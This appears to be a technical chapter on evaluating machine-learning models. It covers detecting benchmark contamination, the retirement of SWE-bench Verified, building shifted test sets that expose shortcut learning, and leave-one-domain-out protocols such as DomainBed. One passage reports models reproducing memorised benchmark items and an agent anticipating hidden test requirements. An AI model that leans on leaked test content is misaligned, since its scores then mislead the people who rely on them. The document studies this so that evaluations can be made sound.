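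Searching training data by meaning can find paraphrased test items. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with data from the later stages of training Olmo 3, an open language model. They converted the data into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looked for training items close to the test items. They could do this only because Olmo 3's developers had published the data, which most leading developers don't do.

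When the training data are secret, a tester can search the web for the test questions instead. *BenchMarker* (2026) did this with Google and used GPT-5 to judge the pages it found. Human judges agreed with 86% of its flags, but it missed many other questions, partly because Google's search API returns only some of the results that people see. Finding a question online doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on it.

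### Asking a model to supply hidden text

Another check needs no access to the training data. The tester hides part of a test item, such as one of the answer options, and asks the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared this method with text matching on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Text matching flagged 13.8% of the questions, while hiding options or words revealed signs of memorisation in 72.5%.

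A model can sometimes work out the hidden text without having seen it in training, so the higher figure doesn't measure the share of questions that leaked. If three of the options are 10, 20 and 40, for example, 30 is a sensible guess for the fourth. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, partly reconstructed the hidden text in 76.6% of cases but never reproduced it exactly.

Evidence of memorisation is stronger when the model writes out a test item that was not in its input. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions). They gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model produced the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer.

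ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It often wrote out the items in their original order, and in one case it copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated the models' scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first place to last, while the other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The correction is deliberately harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without seeing them first. Its score on HumanEval, for example, fell from 100% to under 4%.

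All four models reproduced 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, but this may not be evidence of memorisation. The benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model can often write the second after seeing the first. A result of zero also doesn't prove that the test was absent from the training data, because a model may have memorised items that this prompt didn't lead it to reproduce.

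Qin and colleagues also looked for memorised tests in AI agents, using Terminal-Bench 4.0, where hidden tests check the agent's work. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated possible hidden requirements while solving nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. In a task to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test used, although the instructions gave none. Some of these may be good guesses, since a composer would also know the usual range of each voice.

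### Comparing old questions with new ones

A tester can also write new questions meant to be as difficult as the old ones. If a model does much worse on them, it may have memorised the originals. As with the replication of ImageNet described earlier, it is hard to make sure that the new test matches the old one in difficulty.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k to check scores on GSM8K, a public benchmark of school arithmetic problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems without help from language models. The team matched the two sets by the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

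They then tested whether the new problems matched the old ones. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

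Some models lost up to 8% accuracy on the new problems, and the losses were consistent across several model families, including Phi and Mistral. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which points to memorisation, though the relationship was moderate. Even the models with large losses had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

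If the difficulty of the two sets doesn't match, a clean model can serve as a control:

excess drop = (old − new) for the suspect model − (old − new) for the clean model.

In a small example, *CoEval* trained a model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions and 74% on 100 new ones, a drop of 26 points. GPT-4o-mini, the control, scored 62.5% and 53%, a drop of 9.5 points. The difference of 16.5 points is an estimate of the effect of memorisation. It assumes that the control had not seen the public questions, which is doubtful for a popular benchmark. If it had, the true effect is larger. Because there were only 100 new questions, each score on them also has a margin of error of nine or ten points.

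Newer comparisons often use altered versions of existing tasks instead of new ones. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without a clean control, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from familiarity with the original tasks and how much from harder requirements.

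Comparisons between unrelated benchmarks are even weaker evidence of contamination. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, and zero on DeepSWE, and suggested contamination as a possible reason. But the DeepSWE score could be lower just because that benchmark is much harder.

### Using questions from after the training cutoff

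A model cannot have memorised a question published after its training data were collected. Testers therefore compare its accuracy on questions from before and after that date, and often treat a drop as a sign that the earlier questions were in the training data. Models have shown such drops on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that the difference between a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff depends heavily on how the questions are written. They used a language model to turn theorems from 26 months of mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions. Eight models with various cutoff dates scored slightly higher on questions from papers published after their cutoff, by 2.2 points on average.

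When the team instead removed words from the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, three models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. On 400 papers from the new collection, the drops were smaller, at 0.7 to 2.3 points. The drop on LiveCodeBench also disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems, although the solutions stayed the same.

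A model may have seen the source of a question in training and still show no drop in score on questions from after its training cutoff, because rewording the material makes it harder to recall. A drop can also have other causes, such as later questions being harder or covering newer topics. Questions from after the cutoff are still useful as a clean test if they are not copied from older material, but they are less reliable for showing that contamination did not inflate a model's earlier scores.

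### How unfamiliar were the drawings?

CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, was trained on images from across the web, including many sketches and paintings. It did well when tested on sketches and paintings, while earlier classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs did badly. Many researchers took this as evidence of out-of-distribution robustness, but CLIP may have done well because it had seen similar images in training.

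An earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that this had not removed the test images' domain from the training data. At least 6.4% of the remaining training images were "renditions", the team's term for drawings, paintings and similar images.

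To remove the whole style, the researchers started with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They labelled 19,000 by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the image kept the fine texture of real objects. They used these labels to build classifiers that sorted the rest, and set the confidence thresholds so that 98% of the images selected for each style were correct on a validation set. These strict thresholds excluded most of the images, leaving 57 million in LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition. The team also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

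They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on natural images. Putting renditions back restored the accuracy (third row), which helps to rule out that the filtering had simply produced a poor training set. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

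The team reached the same conclusion using effective robustness, which measures how far a model's accuracy under distribution shift exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy would predict. CLIP trained on LAION-Natural kept its effective robustness on unusual photographs but had much less on renditions.

Earlier claims that CLIP generalises to unseen styles were therefore largely wrong about sketches and paintings, though the model did transfer some of what it learned from photographs. Even the 17.8% may be slightly too high, because with a precision of 98%, about a million images in LAION-Natural could be mislabelled, and some of those may be renditions. The experiment covers only one change of style, but the same doubt applies to any test of an "unseen" domain when nobody has checked the training data, including the data used to pretrain the starting weights.

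### The replacement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case in 2025 and 2026 of a major benchmark losing its standing because of contamination. It consists of 500 real software problems from public code projects, and OpenAI had helped make it a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it.

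OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Because GPT-5 had seen the answers and might have revealed them, a second model checked the strongest cases for hints.

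The benchmark also had faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tasks can be solved only with inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so contamination could have accounted for much of any further progress.

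OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its models could recall much less of it. Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken, a flaw that can make a benchmark a poor test even when it has little contamination.

### Private and public test sets

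Keeping test items private is the simplest protection against copying, but it makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Engineers found the faults in both coding benchmarks by reading the tasks and running the tests. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues also point out that private tests make independent verification difficult (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026). Constantly replacing the questions avoids this, but makes it harder to compare models over time.

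Private test questions can leak too, because testing a commercial model usually requires sending them to the company that runs it. The GSM1k team thought companies were unlikely to train on these questions, but kept some in reserve in case they did. The team published 50 examples and promised to release the full set by June 2025, which would let others check the work once the test was no longer needed.

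The evidence is mixed on whether keeping test data private makes benchmarks last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguished between the best models. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference. This doesn't show that public test sets are safe from contamination, because saturation can result from real progress as well as from leaks.

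Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. A language model converts a question into internal numerical values before it answers. The benchmark's creators would release some of these values and keep the text secret. These values differ between models, so testers would need a reliable way to translate them. Their position paper relies on translation methods developed for other purposes.

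For now, the most practical arrangement is to use both a public and a private test set. Developers and critics can examine the public set, while an independent evaluator scores finished models on a private set built in the same way. A model that does unusually well on the public set compared with its rivals deserves a closer look. But keeping a set private protects only the items in it. If a private test consists of new sketches, a model trained on millions of other sketches is still working in a familiar domain.

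## Choosing a test set that differs in the right way

To measure how well a model will perform in use, a test set must be free of contamination, and its examples must differ from the training data in the ways that the model's users will encounter.

### From a claim to a list of shifts

A tester should first write down who will use the model, on what inputs, and what may change. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays that showed the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube.

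Suppose the developer claims that emergency doctors can use such a model to detect collapsed lungs in untreated patients, at hospitals that supplied no training data. Each part of the claim suggests something that may change.

| What may change | Effect on the data | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner | Different inputs, P(x) | X-rays from other makes of scanner |
| How common the condition is | Different label frequencies, P(y) | Consecutive patients from an emergency department |
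| Patients have no chest tube yet | A shortcut stops predicting the label | X-rays taken before treatment |
| How strictly doctors diagnose | Different labels for the same input, P(y\|x) | Labels from the hospitals that will use the model |
| The mix of patients | Different shares of subgroups, P(g) | A separate score for each group |

The chest tube matters most here because the model is useful only before a doctor has diagnosed the collapsed lung. Testing on X-rays from a new hospital would not reveal the model's reliance on the tube if most of that hospital's patients with collapsed lungs had already received one. The tester has to look specifically for X-rays of patients whose collapsed lungs have not been treated.

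### Artificial corruptions

The cheapest way to change a test set is to alter its images with a program. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and pixelation, to ImageNet's evaluation images at five levels of severity. The result, ImageNet-C, was for years the standard test of this kind. For each corruption c, they added up a model's error rates E at the five levels s and divided by the same sum for AlexNet:

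CE_c = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c).

AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50 averaged 76.7% across the corruptions. On clean images it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), so corruption removed about half of its relative advantage.

Because the objects and labels stay the same, any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption, and the five levels show how quickly the loss grows. The results may not carry over to natural shifts. *ODP Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting a model's accuracy under shift and found that most worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. ImageNet-C can also underestimate how well a model would perform. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that the benchmark assumes a model has learned nothing about a corruption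 even after many exposures to it. A camera on a foggy road, for example, might have hours to adapt.

ImageNet-C's distortions are also now familiar to many models, because the web images they train on include many blurred and compressed photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) offers six stranger distortions as a replacement. One rebuilds each image as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The team measured how far LAION's web images were from each test set using FID, a score that compares the distributions of image features. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

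Nineteen people classified the distorted images in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best participants, whereas people had outperformed models on earlier tests of this kind. The team also treated the models' lower scores on LAION-C as evidence that the images were less familiar. That evidence is weaker, because a distortion can make an image hard to recognise simply by hiding the object. Success on mosaics is little evidence that a model will work on images from a new hospital or camera.

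### Newly collected photographs

Testers can instead collect new photographs under controlled conditions. The best-known example is ObjectNet, the set of household objects mentioned earlier, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues described in 2019. They randomised the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints so that a model cannot rely on an object's usual setting. Object recognition models performed 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks.

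A drop like this shows that models have trouble with such photographs, but not which change caused it. Barbu and colleagues note that ObjectNet is also easier than ImageNet in one way, because most objects are centred and unobstructed. Test sets can also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the intended change. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) found that shifted test sets contain more images with features typical of other classes, such as a sea background that suggests a ship, and that this was a major source of the drop in accuracy.

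Later collections are designed to measure the shift between domains as well as create it. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that NICO++, a set of 200,000 images, came with measures of how much the inputs and their relation to the labels differ between domains. By these measures, earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

### Data from other places and times

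A third option is to split existing data by where or when they were collected. *WILDS* (2021) contains ten datasets of this kind, including 455,954 images of tissue from five hospitals and 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras. In the original experiments, a standard model correctly classified 93.2% of new tissue images from the hospitals in its training data, but 70.3% of images from another hospital.

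For data in tables, such as customer records, a split by date is often closest to actual use, because a company trains on past records and applies the model to future ones. TabReD, a 2024 collection of eight industrial datasets, uses such splits. The ranking of methods on TabReD changed when splits by date replaced random splits.

Splitting data by hospital or date tests a model on real combinations of changes that nobody would think to simulate. But the tester can't identify what changed from a hospital's name or a date alone, and a shortcut the model has learned may work equally well on the training and test data.

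### Edited, selected and generated examples

Small edits can test one feature at a time. To make a contrast set, experts change a test example just enough to change its correct label, for instance by turning "a slow film that is never dull" into "a slow film that is always dull". On the first contrast sets, written for ten language datasets in 2020, accuracy was up to 25% lower than on the original tests. CheckList, a tool from the same year, generates many examples from templates, including edits that should leave the answer unchanged, such as replacing one person's name with another. In a small study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. Both methods give clear evidence, but only about the features that the test writers thought of.

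Testers can also collect examples that a model gets wrong. ImageNet-A, from 2019, consists of natural photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Another network, DenseNet-121, classified only about 2% of them correctly, so the models shared many weaknesses. Such a score does not estimate how often a model will fail in use, because the images were chosen for their difficulty. Comparing models on these images is also unfair to the model used to choose them.

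For agents that learn by trial and error, a program can generate new environments. Procgen, also from 2019, has 16 simple video games with a practically unlimited supply of levels. Agents train on some levels and are tested on others, which shows whether they have memorised the training levels. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. However, the new levels come from the same generator, so they are in-distribution unless the tester also changes the generator's settings.

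### Why many shifted tests miss shortcuts

A model that relies on a shortcut can still do well on a test set that differs from the training data. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, where the test data have features that the training data lack, from correlation shift, where the link between a feature and the label changes. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) illustrates the difference with models that classify faces by gender. When every training photograph showed black hair and every test photograph showed grey hair, the models became less confident. When hair colour was correlated with gender in training and the test set reversed the correlation, the models' predictions reversed too.

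Suppose a model uses only a shortcut that agrees with the correct label in 95% of the training images. It scores 95% on an ordinary test set. On a second test set, where the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, it scores 90%, which looks like good generalisation. Its reliance on the shortcut becomes clear only on a third test set, where the shortcut agrees 10% of the time and the model scores 10%.

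Most models combine shortcuts with features that people intend them to use. To see how such a model behaves, let the label y be +1 or −1 and suppose that two features predict it:

intended feature = c·y + noise,
shortcut = s·y + noise.

The noise in each feature is independent and has a standard normal distribution, so c and s measure how informative the features are. In the test set c stays the same, but s changes to s′. A model adds the intended feature to w times the shortcut and predicts the sign of the result. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy on the test set is

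Φ((c + w s′)/√(1 + w²)).

A model that ignores the shortcut has accuracy Φ(c). The table compares the models when c = 1 and the shortcut alone is 95% accurate in training, which makes s about 1.645. The third model uses both features with the weight that works best on the training data, which is also about 1.645.

| Accuracy of the shortcut alone | Accuracy of the intended feature alone | Accuracy of both together |
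|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 84% | 97% |
| 90% | 84% | 95% |
| 50% | 84% | 70% |
| 10% | 84% | 28% |

On a test set where the shortcut is 90% accurate, the model that uses it beats the one that does not. A tester who relied on this set would choose the wrong model, even though the data had shifted. The order changes only when

s′ < c(√(1 + w²) − 1)/w,

which in this example means that the shortcut alone is less than about 71% accurate. The shortcut does not have to reverse. It only has to become weak enough that using it adds more noise than information.

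Experiments show the same pattern. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated a task in which colour agreed with the label in a share p of the training data and 1 − p of the test data. When p was 98%, a model trained in the ordinary way was only 14% accurate on the test data, while one that used only shape stayed near 85% for every value of p. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. Standard methods did well in the two domains where colour indicated the correct label, but badly in the one where the relationship between colour and label was reversed.

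In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), the researchers linked colour to vehicle type by making more of the trucks white and more of the buses other colours. When they strengthened this link from 75% to 90%, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the trucks' score on a test set without the link fell by 21%.

### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a shift reveals that a model relies on shortcuts. An earlier paper by three of them, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a sufficient condition, which is that the shortcut either reverses in the test data or has a much lower signal-to-noise ratio there. The team calls a benchmark misspecified if models can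 do well on the shifted test while using every correlation in the training data, including the shortcuts.

The researchers proved that when a benchmark meets their conditions, models with higher in-distribution accuracy no longer reliably have higher accuracy under shift. Testers can therefore check a benchmark by comparing accuracy on the two test sets across many models. If the two rise together, the benchmark is probably not penalising shortcuts. Most of the leading datasets they examined failed this check, so the fact that ordinary training often performs best on them is weak evidence that it protects against shortcuts.

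ColoredMNIST passes when the test domain reverses the link between colour and label. Many standard tests fail, including PACS, where models train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches. To find more realistic tests that pass, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic, which might affect who gets a chest X-ray and why.

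A benchmark that fails as a whole may still contain useful examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

1. Train many different models on the same training data and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which of the shifted test examples each model classifies correctly.
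3. Search for a large group of examples on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse.
4. Check that the pattern also holds for models that played no part in the search.

For chest X-rays from a hospital system that supplied no training data, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For a set of wildlife photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained about a quarter of the images. For PACS, it contained only 250 of 3,929 images, so these failures are more common in some datasets than in others.

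Two simpler ways of choosing examples did not work. The correlation was close to zero on the images that models misclassified most often, perhaps because many were just difficult or wrongly labelled. It was mostly positive on the images least similar to the training data. A test set can therefore be hard, or far from the training data, and still not expose shortcuts.

A search through so many examples can find a pattern by chance. The separate models in step 4 reduce this risk, and the result was weaker but still held when those models came from different architecture families. OODSelect does not identify the shortcut, however. In the X-ray subset, one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common than in the full set (68% compared with 61%), but this is only a clue. The method also requires a lot of computing, with up to 4,200 models per dataset, though the team has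 published the subsets it found.

### New materials that were not new to the model

In one example from materials science, supposedly out-of-distribution tests mostly measured interpolation, meaning prediction within the range of the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. They left out one group of materials at a time, such as every compound containing magnesium, and tested the models on that group. This produced over 700 tests across three databases.

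The models did surprisingly well in tests that left out single elements from one database. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. A neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, while a much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68%.

To find out why, the team mapped the materials by the features the models used and checked how many training materials lay near each test material. Other researchers had trained large models on materials with fewer than five elements and described their success on materials with five or more as an emergent ability. But 92% of these test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. Leaving a whole class of crystals out of the training data had a similar weakness. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of another class, so the training data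 can still contain near copies of cubic crystals after all the cubic ones are removed.

Some tests did require extrapolation. When the team held out the oxygen compounds in one database, 87% of them fell outside the well-covered regions. R² was close to 0 for those compounds and above 0.9 for the remaining 13%.

The distinction affects what a developer would conclude about collecting more data. Errors on materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew, but on hydrogen compounds in the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the average error five times as large. A developer who ran only the easier test would expect more data to reduce errors on both.

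The map is only a rough guide. It compresses many features into two dimensions, the cut-off for a well-covered region is somewhat arbitrary, and predictions for some materials in those regions still had large errors.

### Checking that a test set really differs

Before using a shifted test set, a tester can check it in four ways.

1. **Train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs.** Mix equal numbers of both, train on part of the mixture and measure accuracy on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no difference, although a better one might. The highest possible accuracy is ½ + ½D, where D = ½ Σ|P_train(x) − P_test(x)| runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An accuracy of 75% therefore implies that D is at least about 0.5.

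2. **Measure the distance to the nearest training example.** Do this first for ordinary held-out examples and find the distance that 95% of them fall within. Then count how many shifted examples lie further away. If only about 5% do, the test probably requires little extrapolation. The answer depends on how the tester represents the examples, so it is worth trying more than one representation.

3. **Measure the strength of each known shortcut.** Predict the label from the shortcut alone, such as the background of a photograph or the presence of a chest tube, in both the training and the test data. If its accuracy only falls from 95% to 90%, the test set is unlikely to expose a model that relies on it.

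4. **Ask people to label a sample.** If they cannot agree on the answers, a low score may reflect damaged images or wrong labels.

The classifier in the first check may succeed for a trivial reason. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images in ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a classifier might detect the compression and ignore the added fog. The check also compares only the inputs, so it cannot detect a change in their correct labels.

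Even when a shortcut is as strong in the test set as it was in training, the tester can separately score the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, though there may not be many. If the shortcut is right for 90% of 1,000 test images, only 100 remain, and an accuracy of 50% on those has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is usually better to collect more of them.

Testers should check for several shortcuts, because a model that passes a test for one may still rely on others. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) points out that Waterbirds, a widely used set of bird pictures, tests only whether models rely on the background. The paper introduces UrbanCars, which contains two shortcuts, to test whether correcting one makes models rely more on the other. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked question-answering test sets against shortcuts that researchers had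 already documented, and found that the sets differed greatly in how well they measured models' reliance on those shortcuts.

The checks can disagree for good reasons. Two X-rays of the same patient, taken just before and just after a doctor inserts a chest tube, may be close by any measure of distance. But the first is a much better test of the claim about untreated patients than an X-ray from a distant hospital, taken with the tube already in place.

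## Running a cross-domain test

When labelled data come from several domains, a tester can train a model on all but one of them, score it on the one left out, and repeat this with each domain left out in turn. Researchers use this leave-one-domain-out test mainly to compare methods of domain generalisation, which train a model on several domains so that it will work on a new one.

### The procedure

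PACS, for example, contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A test on PACS has six steps:

1. Define the domains by what will be new when people use the model, which here is the style of image. Check that all the domains share the same labels and that no image appears in two of them.
2. Hold one domain out, such as the sketches.
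3. Split each remaining domain into a training part and a validation part, typically 80% and 20%.
4. Train a model with each candidate setting, meaning one full combination of hyperparameters. Choose a setting by a rule fixed in advance that does not use the sketches.
5. Score the chosen model once on the sketches.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other domains, searching for settings afresh each time. Report every domain's score as well as the average.

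The definition of a domain in step 1 can decide the result. *REVELIO* (2025) built models that estimate how demanding a task is for the person doing it. It first tested them on new people, but the training data included other people doing the same activities. When it removed the tested activity from the training data, AUROC (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) fell by 0.05 to 0.09 for three activities and by 0.47 to 0.48 for driving, a drop large enough to reduce a nearly perfect model to guessing.

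### Counting the training runs

With 4 domains, 20 settings and 3 random seeds, one method needs 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 training runs. At half an hour per run, that takes five days on one processor, and comparing ten methods takes 50 days.

These numbers match the standard protocol of DomainBed, a set of programs and datasets for comparing domain generalisation methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) introduced it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, for which they trained 58,000 models. They drew new settings, starting weights and data splits for each of the three repeats, so their error bars include chance variation from the search for settings as well as from training.

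A version that needs less compute tries each of ten settings once, then trains the best one with two more seeds. This takes 12 runs per test domain instead of 60, so PACS, which has four domains, needs 48 runs in total. The error bars show how much the best setting's results vary between runs, but not whether a method won because its search happened to find a good setting.

### Three rules for choosing settings

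Step 4 is difficult because the tester has no validation data from the new domain. DomainBed offers three rules for choosing a setting.

- **Training-domain validation** pools the validation parts of the training domains and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** repeats the main test inside the training data. With sketches as the test domain, the developer trains on two of the other three domains, scores the model on the third, and does this three times for each setting. The setting with the best average wins, and a final model trains with it on all three domains. This assumes that old and new domains come from a common population of domains.
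- **Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, picks the setting that does best on a validation set from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it to see how much better selection could be, and warned that it is not a valid way to benchmark a method. They allowed only one look at the test domain per setting, at the end of training.

Leave-one-domain-out validation also requires the most computation. In the example above, it takes 720 runs to compare the settings and 12 to train the final models.

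The table shows how the choice of rule changed the accuracy of three methods. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is plain training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average error. CORAL also pushes the network's internal features to have the same means and covariances in every domain. IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

| | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain validation |
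|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, average of seven datasets | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL, average of seven datasets | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| IRM, average of seven datasets | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| ERM, ColoredMNIST only | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| IRM, ColoredMNIST only | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |

On ColoredMNIST, IRM beats plain training by ten points when settings are chosen using data from the test domain, but by only half a point when they are chosen using data from the training domains. A paper that used the test domain to choose settings could therefore report a large gain that a developer without labelled data from the new domain would not get.

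Leave-one-domain-out validation gave the lowest averages, although it seems to imitate real use most closely. Much of the shortfall comes from ColoredMNIST. Without that dataset, plain training loses about 1.5 points under this rule instead of 3.4.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a compromise that shortlists the best 16 of 64 settings by training-domain validation, then picks the one with the highest and steadiest accuracy on held-out training domains. Zaveri designed the rule on two datasets and finalised it before testing it on two others. Across 14 test domains, it scored an average of 0.1 points higher than ordinary training-domain validation, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. It gained 2.7 points at one wildlife camera and lost 4.3 on one type of car interior. Training-domain validation is therefore a reasonable default, mostly because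 it takes less computation.

No available rule comes close to choosing the best model, even in domain adaptation, where methods can use unlabelled images from the new domain. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026), a medical imaging study of these methods, the models chosen using the best selection rule were on average 6.4 points less accurate than the best ones available.

### Plain training as the standard to beat

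Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned plain training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), matched the specialised methods. ERM averaged 81.9% across four datasets, compared with 81.6% for the best published competitor on each. The comparison favours ERM because some competitors used ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-50, and the larger network added almost four points.

The stronger evidence comes from rerunning all the methods under the same conditions. With training-domain validation, the thirteen specialised methods averaged between 63.3% and 67.5%, and ERM averaged 66.6%. With leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points, although the paper states that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any validation rule. None of the improvements was statistically significant. Many of the methods have settings that make them behave like ERM, which helps to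 explain why the scores were so close.

Comparisons with published scores still mislead. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, the published accuracies are 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for a variant called IB-ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods and reports 49.0% for ERM and 50.3% for IB-ERM, which reduces IB-ERM's lead from about ten points to about one.

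The largest recent test supports the DomainBed result for methods that change only the training objective. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) trained over 410,000 models to recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. None of the twelve alternatives they tested significantly beat ERM on data from new collections or with the phone in a new position on the body.

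Combining a tuned version of ERM with a change to the network's architecture improved results on new collections by 2.9 points. The best combination for new positions gained 4.9 points. Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on the test domains, so these gains for the top combinations are probably somewhat too high.

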